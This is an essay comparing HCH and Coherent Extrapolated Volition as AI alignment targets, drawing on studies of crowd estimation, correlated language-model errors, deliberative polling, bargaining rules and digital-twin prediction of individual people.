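More guesses by one person reduce only the noise, while guesses by more people also reduce the effect of personal biases. An unlimited number of guesses by one person is therefore as accurate as one guess each from 1 + σ²/τ² people, where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of personal bias. In the casino data, the variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise, which gives about 1.5 people. Allowing for unlimited delays between guesses raised this to between 1.75 and 1.99 people.

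HCH's copies are closer to one person guessing repeatedly than to a crowd. If a question is like estimating the number of objects in a glass, designers would gain more from adding a second base person than from adding any number of copies of the first. But a crowd doesn't remove the error its members share. In 2015, more than 160,000 people guessed how many casino chips were in a glass, and the typical guess, measured by the geometric mean, was 86% too high. An AI that gives people missing facts, as CEV's does, would tell them that there were 22,186 chips.

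People can make their own guesses more varied without waiting between them. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, participants made one of their estimates from another person's perspective. Averaging a person's estimates improved on the first one for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but did no better than averaging two different people's own estimates. Repetition also helps with tasks other than estimation. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found, with 113 participants, that pooling one observer's repeated decisions improved accuracy at matching unfamiliar faces.

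These experiments probably underestimate HCH, because its copies could do more than guess again. One could estimate the volume of the glass, another could estimate the size of a chip, and a third could check the method for mistakes. None of the studies measured that kind of cooperation. The studies also used questions with known answers. If two people disagree about how much animals matter, nobody can check whether the average of their views is closer to the truth.

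### Shared errors among language models

Language models allow a closer comparison with copies, because a researcher can ask one model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used data from 53 students who drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each. On 77% of these, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, compared with 52% of all the GPQA questions, so strong agreement was hardly any evidence that the answer was right.

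The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and are well behind the best models of 2026, so the error rates are out of date. The students also wrote their own prompts. But chance doesn't explain the result, since on 28% of the questions gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them. Reasoning helped more than repetition. When the smaller gpt-4.1-mini answered directly, 39% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 28% when it reasoned step by step first. This supports the idea that HCH's copies should divide up the reasoning instead of voting on the conclusion.

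Using different language models removes fewer shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. A copy of H who checks another copy's work could likewise accept mistakes that H would make.

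A majority vote can also reject a right answer that some voters gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

If one copy of Fred finds the hatred and nine do not, a vote will similarly discard the discovery. But unlike the models in these studies, that copy can explain his reasons. Explanation may be enough in mathematics, because one copy with a valid proof can convince the rest. It is less reliable when the flaw affects what H accepts as a good reason.

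### Telling a flaw from a value

CEV removes more of these flaws than HCH does, but removing a flaw requires a standard for what counts as one. A designer with a bad standard could delete something people treasure. For example, Yudkowsky values naughtiness and "juvenile mischief" in humanity as well as love, fairness and "serene wisdom", but a filter for immaturity would remove the mischief.

He used to support a libertarianism so strict that nobody could affect anyone else, even slightly, without consent. He later became unsure because that rule would eliminate much of human nature, including parts he thought worth keeping.

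Fred's hatred of Steve may not be purely a flaw. If Steve has hurt Fred's sister, some of what Fred feels is concern for her. Yudkowsky has the AI work out what Fred would want with less hatred, but he doesn't say how much less. With a little less, Fred might want Steve exiled instead of killed, but with none, he might no longer care enough to protect his sister. HCH avoids this problem because it leaves both Fred's concern and his hatred as they are.

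Yudkowsky replies that the standard comes from people's own wishes. Fred already thinks hatred is a flaw, so the designers don't have to decide that it is.

But people can be wrong about their own flaws. A man who grew up believing that his attraction to other men is a sickness may wish to be rid of it as sincerely as Fred wishes to be rid of his hatred. If the AI simply granted the man's wish, it would remove part of his capacity for love.

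The AI's prediction about the celestial beings suggests how CEV could distinguish between the two men. Fred would still want to stop hating after he stopped believing the myth. The other man might lose his wish once he learned that his attraction isn't an illness and harms nobody. The AI should therefore correct people's beliefs before it acts on their wishes about their character. This would not catch every mistake, because a person can keep feeling ashamed long after giving up the belief that caused the shame.

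HCH still needs a standard, since its designers have to choose a base person. If they reject Fred because he is hateful, they have decided that hatred is a flaw. Yudkowsky objected to a similar plan, in which programmers write their own criteria for wisdom and kindness and the AI searches for leaders who meet them. He called this "taking over the world by proxy". He also asked what would happen if the best people were not good enough. They would need extrapolating too, and then there would be no reason to extrapolate only them.

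Choosing a person is still easier to check than changing one. Designers can look at how a candidate has treated enemies over many years and ask people who know the candidate. Nobody has met Fred without his hatred, so there is no track record against which to check the AI's prediction that he would be horrified at his earlier self.

### Someone who endorses their hatred

Yudkowsky's reply depends on Fred wanting to be better, so the hardest test is a Fred who is proud of hating Steve. He thinks forgiveness is cowardly and wants to hate Steve more, so making him more like the person he wishes he were would make him worse. When the AI asks whether he wants this hatred to count toward his volition, he says yes.

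More knowledge may still help if Fred's pride rests on a mistake. If he thinks that only his hatred keeps his family safe, he may let it go when he learns that Steve is no threat to them. Growing up with other people might weaken his hatred too. But some people could know everything about Steve, think about it for years and hate him just as much. If Fred is one of them, he has no flaw to remove by his own standard, and a designer who removed the hatred anyway would be using a different standard.

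Fred's standard may also change with age. Sobel objects that an idealized adviser's views depend on when the idealization starts, so one person may have several advisers who disagree. A proud Fred of 25 and a tired Fred of 60 might want opposite things. The post co-written by crazy88 suggests a parliament of versions of the same person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, who vote and trade. This parliament could overrule the young Fred if he mellows in most versions, but it will confirm his hatred if he hardens in most of them. The post also warns that choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane.

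CEV's remaining protection is other people's opposition. Steve doesn't want to die, and most people probably don't want the AI to kill for private grudges. Together they can stop Fred's wish from affecting what the AI does, even though the wish remains part of his volition. This works for a hatred that few people share. If most people shared a hatred and endorsed it, nothing in CEV would remove it. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who altered the procedure just to get the right result might as well abandon it.

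HCH has no such protection if this Fred is the base person. A copy who discovers the hatred will report it to another copy who is proud of it, and a larger budget only gives them more time to plan. The only safeguard is for the designers to notice the hatred before they choose him.

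## Whether people would converge, and what happens if they do not

If Fred is proud of his hatred for Steve, other people protect Steve only if most of them would not share that hatred on reflection. If everyone would reach the same conclusions with enough thought, HCH's designers could pick almost any careful person as the base and get the same answers. If people would still disagree, HCH's designers have a reason to consult more than one person, and CEV's designers need a way to weigh people's wishes and a policy for conflicts between them.

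### The person in the padded cell

Yudkowsky warned that CEV should not extrapolate who you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. That extrapolation would be inaccurate because people live among others.

The padded cell is a warning about what isolation turns a person into. HCH looks a lot like it, since H's only company is copies of H, but a copy in weak HCH has only a day to be changed by isolation. H also arrives with decades of friendships and arguments, and can read what other people have written if the room has a library.

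H can hear objections only from copies of H. Suppose H has to decide whether a town should allow a noisy religious festival that H dislikes. A copy can argue for the festival, but only as H understands it. A neighbor who celebrates it might say that the argument is clever but has nothing to do with why she goes. The problem grows as copies build on one another's work. In strong HCH, the shared memory could fill with customs and assumptions that no outsider has ever questioned.

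There is some evidence that people's views become more extreme when they talk with like-minded people. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Groups from Boulder, a liberal city, became more liberal, groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. Copies of H would be more like-minded than any of these groups, although they might feel less need to impress one another.

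### HCH with more than one person

Designers could give each of several people a separate tree and combine the answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each consult their own copies about policies A, B and C. Ana's tree ranks them A, B, C, Ben's ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe's ranks them C, A, B. Two rankings place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so majority voting can't identify a best policy. More computation won't help if these rankings are what the three people really think.

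The HCH trees could bargain instead. The designers would then have to decide how to measure what each person cares about, how much weight each person gets and what happens if the trees fail to agree. They could let the trees choose these rules, but they would need another rule in case the trees chose differently. Yudkowsky had the same worry about starting CEV from separate individual volitions. The designers could also let the trees replace the rules by unanimous agreement, but then a single tree could keep a bad rule in place forever.

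The other way to extend HCH is to use a mixed group as the base. Let G be twelve people who share a room for a day and answer each question together. Then

HCH_G(Q) = G(Q, HCH_G), for every question Q.

A budget ends the recursion, as before. Every copy is now a copy of the whole meeting, so the neighbor who likes the festival can object before the answer goes up the tree. The casino guesses also suggest that a second person corrects more errors than another copy of the first person.

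However, the designers must say how a meeting reaches its answer. If the most confident member usually gets their way, they will do so in a billion rooms. If all twelve must agree, many questions will go unanswered. The designers still have to choose the twelve, too. They could put different groups in different rooms, which would spread influence more widely, but the group in the top room would still give the final answer.

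### How CEV weighs agreement

In CEV, a preference counts for more when more people hold it and when they hold it more strongly, whether from emotion or settled conviction. Opposition counts against it, but less if the opponents are muddled. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing these wishes. The simplest one would multiply the number of people by the strength of their wish, so the 10% would balance the 60% if each person in the 10% cared six times as much. If the majority's muddle halved the weight of its wish, the minority would only have to care three times as much. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to counter agreement than to create it, so the minority's wish might not need to be even that strong.

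Any formula for combining people's wishes needs a common scale for them. One person may be furious about a parking space while another calmly gives up a career for a principle. An AI that could read both minds would know how strong their emotions were, but it would still need a rule for weighing emotion against settled conviction. The designers have to choose that rule before the AI can work out what humanity wants, since the rule affects the result.

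### Why agreement might grow

In reply to readers' questions, Yudkowsky said that CEV does not force volitions to cohere, and that the AI may find nothing humanity can be said to want. But he expected extrapolation to increase agreement, because some people disagree only about facts and others have settled for poor solutions that they would abandon after more thought. He attributed other conflicts to impulses that people wish were weaker or would not want the AI to count.

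He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel while love adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. But hatreds cancel only when they are mutual and the sides are evenly matched. If most people hate the same small group, there is too little opposing hatred to cancel theirs.

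The LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that values depend too much on circumstances for there to be anything a person "really" wants. A hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals might, in another life, have become a vegetarian mathematician. One commenter replied that the AI would ask the improved hunter what his earlier self should want, not what he now wants for himself, and that people can recommend a movie they have no desire to see again. This reply removes one source of disagreement, since improved people need not impose their new tastes on anyone. But the hunter could grow up further in different ways, and his advice might still depend on which way he did.

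Another commenter compared CEV to designing a utopia for dogs. Dogs would probably be content with any of many designs, and the same may be true of people. If so, an AI would only need to find a future that everyone could live with, even if people did not all converge on it. But someone else pointed out that people could end up content with a future they would not have willingly chosen.

### What happens when real people deliberate

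Nobody can observe an extrapolated person, but researchers have measured what happens when people learn more, reason better or talk to their opponents.

The most encouraging results come from deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of people study an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) analyzed a 2019 event where more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend reading balanced briefings, talking in small moderated groups and questioning experts. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving newborn children government savings bonds fell from 62% to 21%.

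This is far from the idealized case. The voters had one weekend and lived under the same constitution. They discussed policies, on which people with different values can often agree. Some may have moderated their views because they liked the people at their table. CEV would count that kind of influence if people wanted it counted.

Better reasoning may not bring people closer to agreement without better motives. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a table of results, which required comparing proportions instead of raw counts. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, the most numerate people were the most divided by party. They were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right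 answer if it suited their politics, versus 25 points for the less numerate. Later replications have had mixed results.

If the effect is real, it is a bigger problem for HCH, whose copies share H's loyalties, than for CEV, in which the AI would tell people what the table shows. But the study suggests that disagreement could increase under CEV if people "thought faster" before the other changes took effect.

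Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a language model to mediate between people in Britain. Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a political question. The model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it after their criticism. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The increase is modest, and people can endorse the same statement for different reasons. A model trained to produce wording everyone will accept may also produce wording vague enough to hide the dispute.

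### Why present agreement may not last

An AI following CEV might extrapolate people's views much further than a weekend's discussion would take them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons not to expect present agreement to survive that much extrapolation.

People agree mostly about things that are useful for many purposes. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. With powerful enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people hardly have preferences, and the second would consider much of that worthless.

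People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. When such pressure shapes people's sincere beliefs, their agreement is weak evidence that they would have reached the same view independently.

In the essay's main image, two people who set off from the same spot must still be close together after ten meters, but may not be after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by five degrees, they will be less than a meter apart after ten meters and almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their moral views may be close only because they have barely started.

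People who start with different views could still converge if good arguments draw them toward the same conclusions. Forethought accepts that superintelligent advisers could settle many factual disputes and correct obvious errors of reasoning. Each person might run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. But people with different starting points might choose different ways to reflect, and could end up far apart without making any factual or logical mistakes.

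Past moral progress, such as the turn against slavery, is also weaker evidence than it seems. People tend to approve of the values they grew up with, and modern values might be more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Many past reforms also came about because the victims organized and protested, which the roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day cannot do.

Forethought sets a very high standard, however. It asks whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, and it thinks only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give civilization only emergency first aid, which requires much less agreement, since two people who disagree about bliss can both want to stop a plague. Forethought's doubts are a bigger problem for a CEV that tries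 to settle the whole future. Forethought expects a very good future is most likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade.

### Where people still disagree

If people agree about some matters and not others, CEV acts only on the matters they agree about. Arbital gives the example of an AI that finds that almost everyone wants to avoid being turned into paperclips, but that people don't agree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

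Leaving a matter alone is harmless if the disagreement is about pizza, but it can favor one side in other disputes. If half of extrapolated humanity wanted to allow factory farming and the other half wanted to ban it, an AI that did nothing would let the farms continue. People who like things as they are may therefore get their way just by preventing the agreement that change requires.

Sometimes the AI can help people who don't agree. If two people want different juices and it can bring only one kind, Arbital suggests finding a kind they both like. If there isn't one, the AI can look for a juice that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and decide who wins by a coin flip or similar method. One person's preferences can also conflict, as when someone choosing a pizza topping prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could ask what they would choose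 from all three at once, or let them order their own pizza and make sure it isn't poisonous.

According to Arbital, if people seemed to agree about nothing, not even about avoiding a universe full of paperclips, the definition of extrapolation would probably be a bad one. Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI try a few definitions. It could adjust how far to extrapolate and try two orders for the steps, and it should take the first adequate result instead of searching for the best. A person with the power to stop it would then check the result. If no version produced agreement, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and fail.

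Limiting how many definitions the programmers can try is sensible because agreement can appear by accident. Suppose each definition has a 1% chance of producing agreement that reflects only how the programmers wrote it. The chance of at least one false success is then about 2% with two independent tries and about 63% with a hundred.

### A selfish majority

People might also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule would not harm any of the voters. The 80% might also vote to exclude the 20% from all later decisions.

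If HCH's designers picked a base person at random from this population, they would have an 80% chance of getting a selfish one. A good judge of character would do better, but nobody else would have a say.

A reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that CEV puts basic rights to a vote. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from the minds of people who believe in it. He argued that if most extrapolated people did not believe in the right, a programmer who wrote it in anyway would be taking over the world. He thought humanity would probably add a bill of rights to whatever replaced CEV, but he didn't trust himself to write one, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

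Yudkowsky would let the programmers reject the outcome by shutting the AI down before it is finally set in motion, but he would not let them steer it. They could then start again from an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or from an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three options gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

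Arbital describes a more formal safeguard for a case in which 90% of people are selfish. The AI first works out what everyone's CEV would do. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them approve or reject the result without changing it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' volitions and welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this fallback too, the AI shuts down safely.

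Both votes need safeguards. The AI has to remove any worry about the check from the people it extrapolates, because otherwise they might change their wishes to pass it. It also has to stop the contributors from rejecting the first result just because they would prefer the fallback. They should judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

The fallback is meant to make objections self-defeating, because a person who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others can't easily complain when others leave out his selfish part. But it is hard to tell which parts of a person are selfish. A mother might care about most people and still use unchecked power to save her child at a stranger's expense, and the AI would have to decide whether that part of her counts as selfish.

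The safeguard also relies on the contributors being less selfish than the majority. If they were just as selfish, they would approve the first result. The safeguard gives them a veto that nobody else has. A veto is much less dangerous than control, but people outside the project would have to trust its members to use it only against horrific results.

### Whose volitions count, and how much

Leaving people out after a vote is similar to leaving them out at the start, so the choice of extrapolation base matters here too. Arbital gives further reasons for restricting the extrapolation base to living humans. Extrapolated animals might want something awful, such as to rule as god-emperors over other suffering animals. Sentient beings elsewhere in the universe might have volitions as alien as a parasitic wasp's. The dead are less worrying, but they can't protest or withdraw their support.

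That last argument is about politics more than justice, and it doesn't explain why CEV includes babies and isolated tribes, who can't protest either. Arbital argues that ignoring powerless living people would be much worse than ignoring the dead, and that the relatives of those living people might object. So whom CEV includes depends partly on who can cause trouble and partly on who deserves consideration.

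A commenter on the Arbital page thought that people would still argue about whom to include and how much weight to give them. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants equal weight for every creature the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence. Dennis would include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include future generations. The commenter doubted that any of these was a strong Schelling point, meaning an option people would settle on without negotiating.

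The commenter also questioned whether equal weights would stop people from fighting over AI. For that purpose, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would instead take away nearly all the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. A much richer future would reduce the conflict for people who only want happy, normal lives, but not for those who care about what happens in the world as a whole, because two people with incompatible plans for the galaxies can't both get what they want, however many galaxies there are.

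The reply on the page pointed to new sections on selfish majorities and on including everyone. These sections give reasons why equal weights are fair but don't show that powerful people would accept them. Carol's weights might better prevent a fight before anyone builds the AI, but Alice's are easier to defend to everyone else. Designers who gave each person an HCH tree and had the trees bargain would face the same choice.

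### The spoiler argument

The spiteful minority that worried Yudkowsky in 2023 would get its power from the bargaining rules. To give weight to minorities with strong preferences, the Arbital article suggested the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates have limited influence and can use more of it on the decisions they care about most. People who cared deeply about animals could then protect them from a majority that cared little.

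Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, noticed a flaw in how the delegates negotiate. They must act as if a lottery weighted by votes will settle the matter, although it never does. This stops a bare majority from doing whatever it likes to minorities. But it also means each delegate expects that, if the talks fail, there is some chance the worst person in the parliament will get their way.

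Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Call them spoilers. If an ordinary person wins the lottery, the other 99% of people each get a future worth 1, where 0 is a future with nothing in it. If a spoiler wins, they each get −100. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

to each of them. They would rather accept an empty future than take that chance, so they would give up everything they had hoped for to avoid it.

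If a share p of people are spoilers who can inflict harm h, the lottery is worse than nothing when h > (1 − p)/p.

| Share of spoilers | Harm that makes the lottery worse than nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 person in 5 | More than 4 |
| 1 person in 100 | More than 99 |
| 1 person in 10,000 | More than 9,999 |

The first row fits an example from a review of Cederborg's post, in which five people, one of them a sadist, divide cake and spankings. The other four will give up their cake if a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good.

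The outcome is worse if a superintelligence can invent punishments far beyond anything people have imagined. With 1% spoilers and a harm of 10,000, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 100, or −99.01. The other delegates would then agree to a guaranteed future worth −99, which is almost as bad as the hell in the first example. In Cederborg's version, religious fanatics want heretics to suffer as much as possible, and the heretics' delegates vote for a lesser punishment to avoid the maximum one. Refusing to compromise would not help them, because the fanatics sincerely want the maximum punishment.

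This is a strong reason not to make a random dictator the fallback if negotiations fail, but it does not refute every version of CEV. Under the 2004 rules, the AI would not create a hell, because the 99% would strongly oppose the spoilers' wish and there would be no agreement to act on. Bargainers could similarly agree that nothing happens if their talks fail. The spoilers would then have no threat, but they could still block anything good if every deal needed unanimous consent.

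Cederborg proposes a different repair. The AI would ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless the preference expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approved of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would not count, so their delegates could no longer threaten him with it. The AI would still need to know what counts as concern, because a fanatic might sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the terms would be enough.

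Readers suggested other repairs. One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* asked why the designers shouldn't exclude fanatics, but added that excluding anyone makes it harder for people to agree on a target. Another reader, in a discussion of the same post, proposed that no outcome should include anyone who does not consent to being there, and that people should be able to erase others' knowledge of them.

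Cederborg concludes more broadly that no AI that does what a group wants gives Steve meaningful control over how it treats him, because billions of other people outweigh him. The selfish 80% would be as dangerous to Steve as the spoilers and would not need a lottery. The proposed rule would protect him from both. As stated, though, it protects only people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. The artificial people whom the selfish majority wants to torture do not exist yet, so they have no veto.

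## Which target is safer to specify

The spoilers in Cederborg's example get their power from one assumption about what happens if bargaining fails, so the result would be terrible even if the rest of CEV's definition were perfect. HCH has no bargaining rules to get wrong, but a careless choice of base person could do as much harm. To compare the two, we need to know how likely designers are to write each definition wrongly, how much damage a small mistake would do, and whether anyone would notice it in time.

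### What the designers must define

Suppose the question is whether to ban factory farming. For HCH, the designers have to supply a person, a question format and a budget.

The question has to say which animals and methods the ban covers. If H can only answer yes or no, H can't recommend banning cages but allowing barns. If H can write anything, somebody has to interpret the result, and an H who considers another problem more urgent might write about that instead. The designers also have to decide what H can read, because a library chosen by the poultry industry might lead to a different answer from one chosen by its critics.

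CEV similarly needs a model of each person, a form for the output and a limit on how far to extrapolate. It needs five other definitions as well.

| What CEV adds | What the designers must settle before the farming question has an answer |
|---|---|
| Upgrades | Whether "knew more" means knowing the facts about hens' pain, or also having watched hens die |
| Social interaction | Whether farmers and animal activists grow up as neighbors, and which of their influences on each other count |
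| Extrapolation base | Whether to extrapolate only living humans, or the hens too |
| Weighing rule | How far a minority's strong opposition outweighs a majority's mild liking for cheap meat |
| Self-replacement rule | How much agreement people need to replace the procedure, for instance with one that gives hens a vote |

The rule for weighing people's wishes could alone decide whether animals are hurt. Arbital predicts that most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply everything else they wanted, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This holds only if the rule gives extra weight to strong wishes. If each person had one vote, a majority that slightly preferred bacon from real pigs would win.

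A longer list gives designers more chances to go wrong. If they got each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would get all three of HCH's items right 73% of the time and all eight of CEV's right 43% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate HCH's advantage, because the choice of H counts as one item but settles everything about H's character. HCH's definition is short because it relies so heavily on a human brain, which designers don't have to describe.

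Each of CEV's items is also harder to specify, partly because, according to Arbital, the terms are value-laden. A designer deciding whether watching a slaughterhouse counts as learning a fact or as being emotionally manipulated is already taking a side in the argument about farming. Setting HCH's budget at ten levels doesn't require that kind of judgment.

Arbital also calls CEV a "weird goal" because it involves recursion. HCH is recursive too, but each level repeats the same step. In CEV, the extrapolated people can change the rules of extrapolation, and the new rules determine what people want next. An engineer tracing a strange result to its cause might have to look through several versions of the procedure, most of which no human wrote.

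CEV also gives the AI an open-ended mission to carry out on its own. If an AI only has to answer a question about farming, its job ends when someone reads the answer. An AI following CEV would have to enforce the ban, deal with smugglers and decide what to do about wild animals, and its makers could never call the job done. This drawback comes from using a target to direct an autonomous system, so HCH would share it if engineers used HCH that way.

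### How much damage a small mistake does

Many mistakes in specifying either target would hardly matter. If designers meant to give HCH ten levels but typed nine, they would lose nine-tenths of the labor but probably get the same answer about farming. If CEV's designers accidentally left out a town of ten thousand people, the other eight billion would still want much the same things.

Other mistakes are as easy to make but disastrous. If the definition of HCH omits the lowest level, it may have several solutions, some of them bad. In the version of CEV that *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* criticizes, the fatal mistake was the choice of lottery that delegates must imagine as the alternative to a deal. Since the lottery never takes place, engineers watching the AI would see only delegates striking bargains, and might take this as a sign that the system was working.

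Yudkowsky thought the programmers' choices might have a huge effect on humanity's destiny, and that a bird chirping outside their window might too. But a different future isn't necessarily worse, and he cared only that people ended up somewhere good. If many versions of CEV lead to good futures, the designers don't need to find one exact definition. The same could be true of HCH, since many prudent people might give acceptable answers about farming.

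In both targets, people can also repair some mistakes in the specification, but only if they can still recognize them. People in CEV could vote to change a weighing rule that they found unfair, and H could notice that the library was one-sided and ask for more books. But if the designers defined "knew more" in a way that left out what hens feel, the extrapolated people wouldn't know that anything was missing, and they might approve the definition unanimously. Similarly, an H in HCH who has never doubted that animals are property is unlikely to ask a copy to check.

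### What people can test in advance

Real people can run a small version of HCH. With the budget cousin_it proposed, a two-level tree needs 11 workers and a three-level tree needs 111. Nobody can copy H, so either different people would have to fill the places or H would have to fill them on different days. The experimenters could then compare the tree's answer with H's own answer after studying the same question for six months. If ten people with a day each can't match one person with six months, adding more levels may not help.

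In an early experiment of this kind, Ought (2020) had participants share the work of evaluating arguments for true or false claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. With no argument to evaluate, people did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, but they beat chance with one or two layers of supporting steps. For false claims, more layers also made it more likely that someone would find a bad step.

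Ought called the analysis exploratory and warned that the method had limitations. But the result suggests that people who each see very little can sometimes catch an error together. The analysis didn't test whether they can come up with the right argument, which the copies would also have to do for factory farming.

Debate approximates a large tree with less work because the judge only follows the points the sides dispute. In an early test of debate, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave people hard multiple-choice questions and limited time with the text. Reading counter-arguments did not make their answers more accurate, which matched an earlier study's mostly null results. The judges could decline to answer when they were unsure, as a cautious H would.

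Both experiments are old, and arguments from today's models may help judges more or mislead them more. The 2026 data from Ding's students offer some newer support for dividing up a problem, since gpt-4.1-mini was confidently wrong less often when it reasoned in steps. But one model's step-by-step reasoning is much less fragmented than the reasoning of a tree of people who never meet.

To test CEV fully, researchers would need to know what humanity would want if it were wiser, and nobody knows that. They could run partial tests, such as hiding the results of a deliberative poll from an AI and having it predict how a weekend of study changed each participant's mind. They could also give it someone's opinions at 20 and have it predict that person's opinions at 50. An AI that failed these tests would be a poor choice for extrapolating what anyone would want. But one that passed might only have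 learned how people do change, which includes becoming tired and bitter, and it would still have to distinguish those changes from maturing.

The full-sized HCH can't be checked against known answers either. No one knows what H would conclude about farming after three million person-years, and a tree that works well with three levels could go wrong at the seventh. The advantage of HCH is that the small version follows the same definition as the large one, so its failures are informative. CEV can't be tested this way because there is no small version of humanity growing up together for fifty years.

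### How well models predict particular people

Both targets depend on predicting people. HCH requires an AI that can predict how H would respond to questions nobody has asked H, and CEV requires models of people that are accurate enough to modify. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI can predict people using digital twins, language models that use a person's past answers to predict their other answers.

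In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The original version reported that a language model given the transcripts could predict people's answers to the General Social Survey with 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures.

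| Method of prediction | Answers that match the person's |
|---|---|
| Always choose the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Detailed knowledge of a person closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency of the person's own answers. It didn't help predict choices in games played for real money, where the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

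The inconsistency in the last row of the table is a problem for HCH's definition as well as its approximation. If people contradict themselves on a fifth of survey questions within two weeks, "what H would say" depends on the day. The designers would have to choose one date or have H answer on many days and combine the results.

Digital twins do worse on unfamiliar questions. *Twin-2K-500* is a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people's own answers when asked again, though they reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects the researchers examined. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their answers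 with their twins'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographics and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

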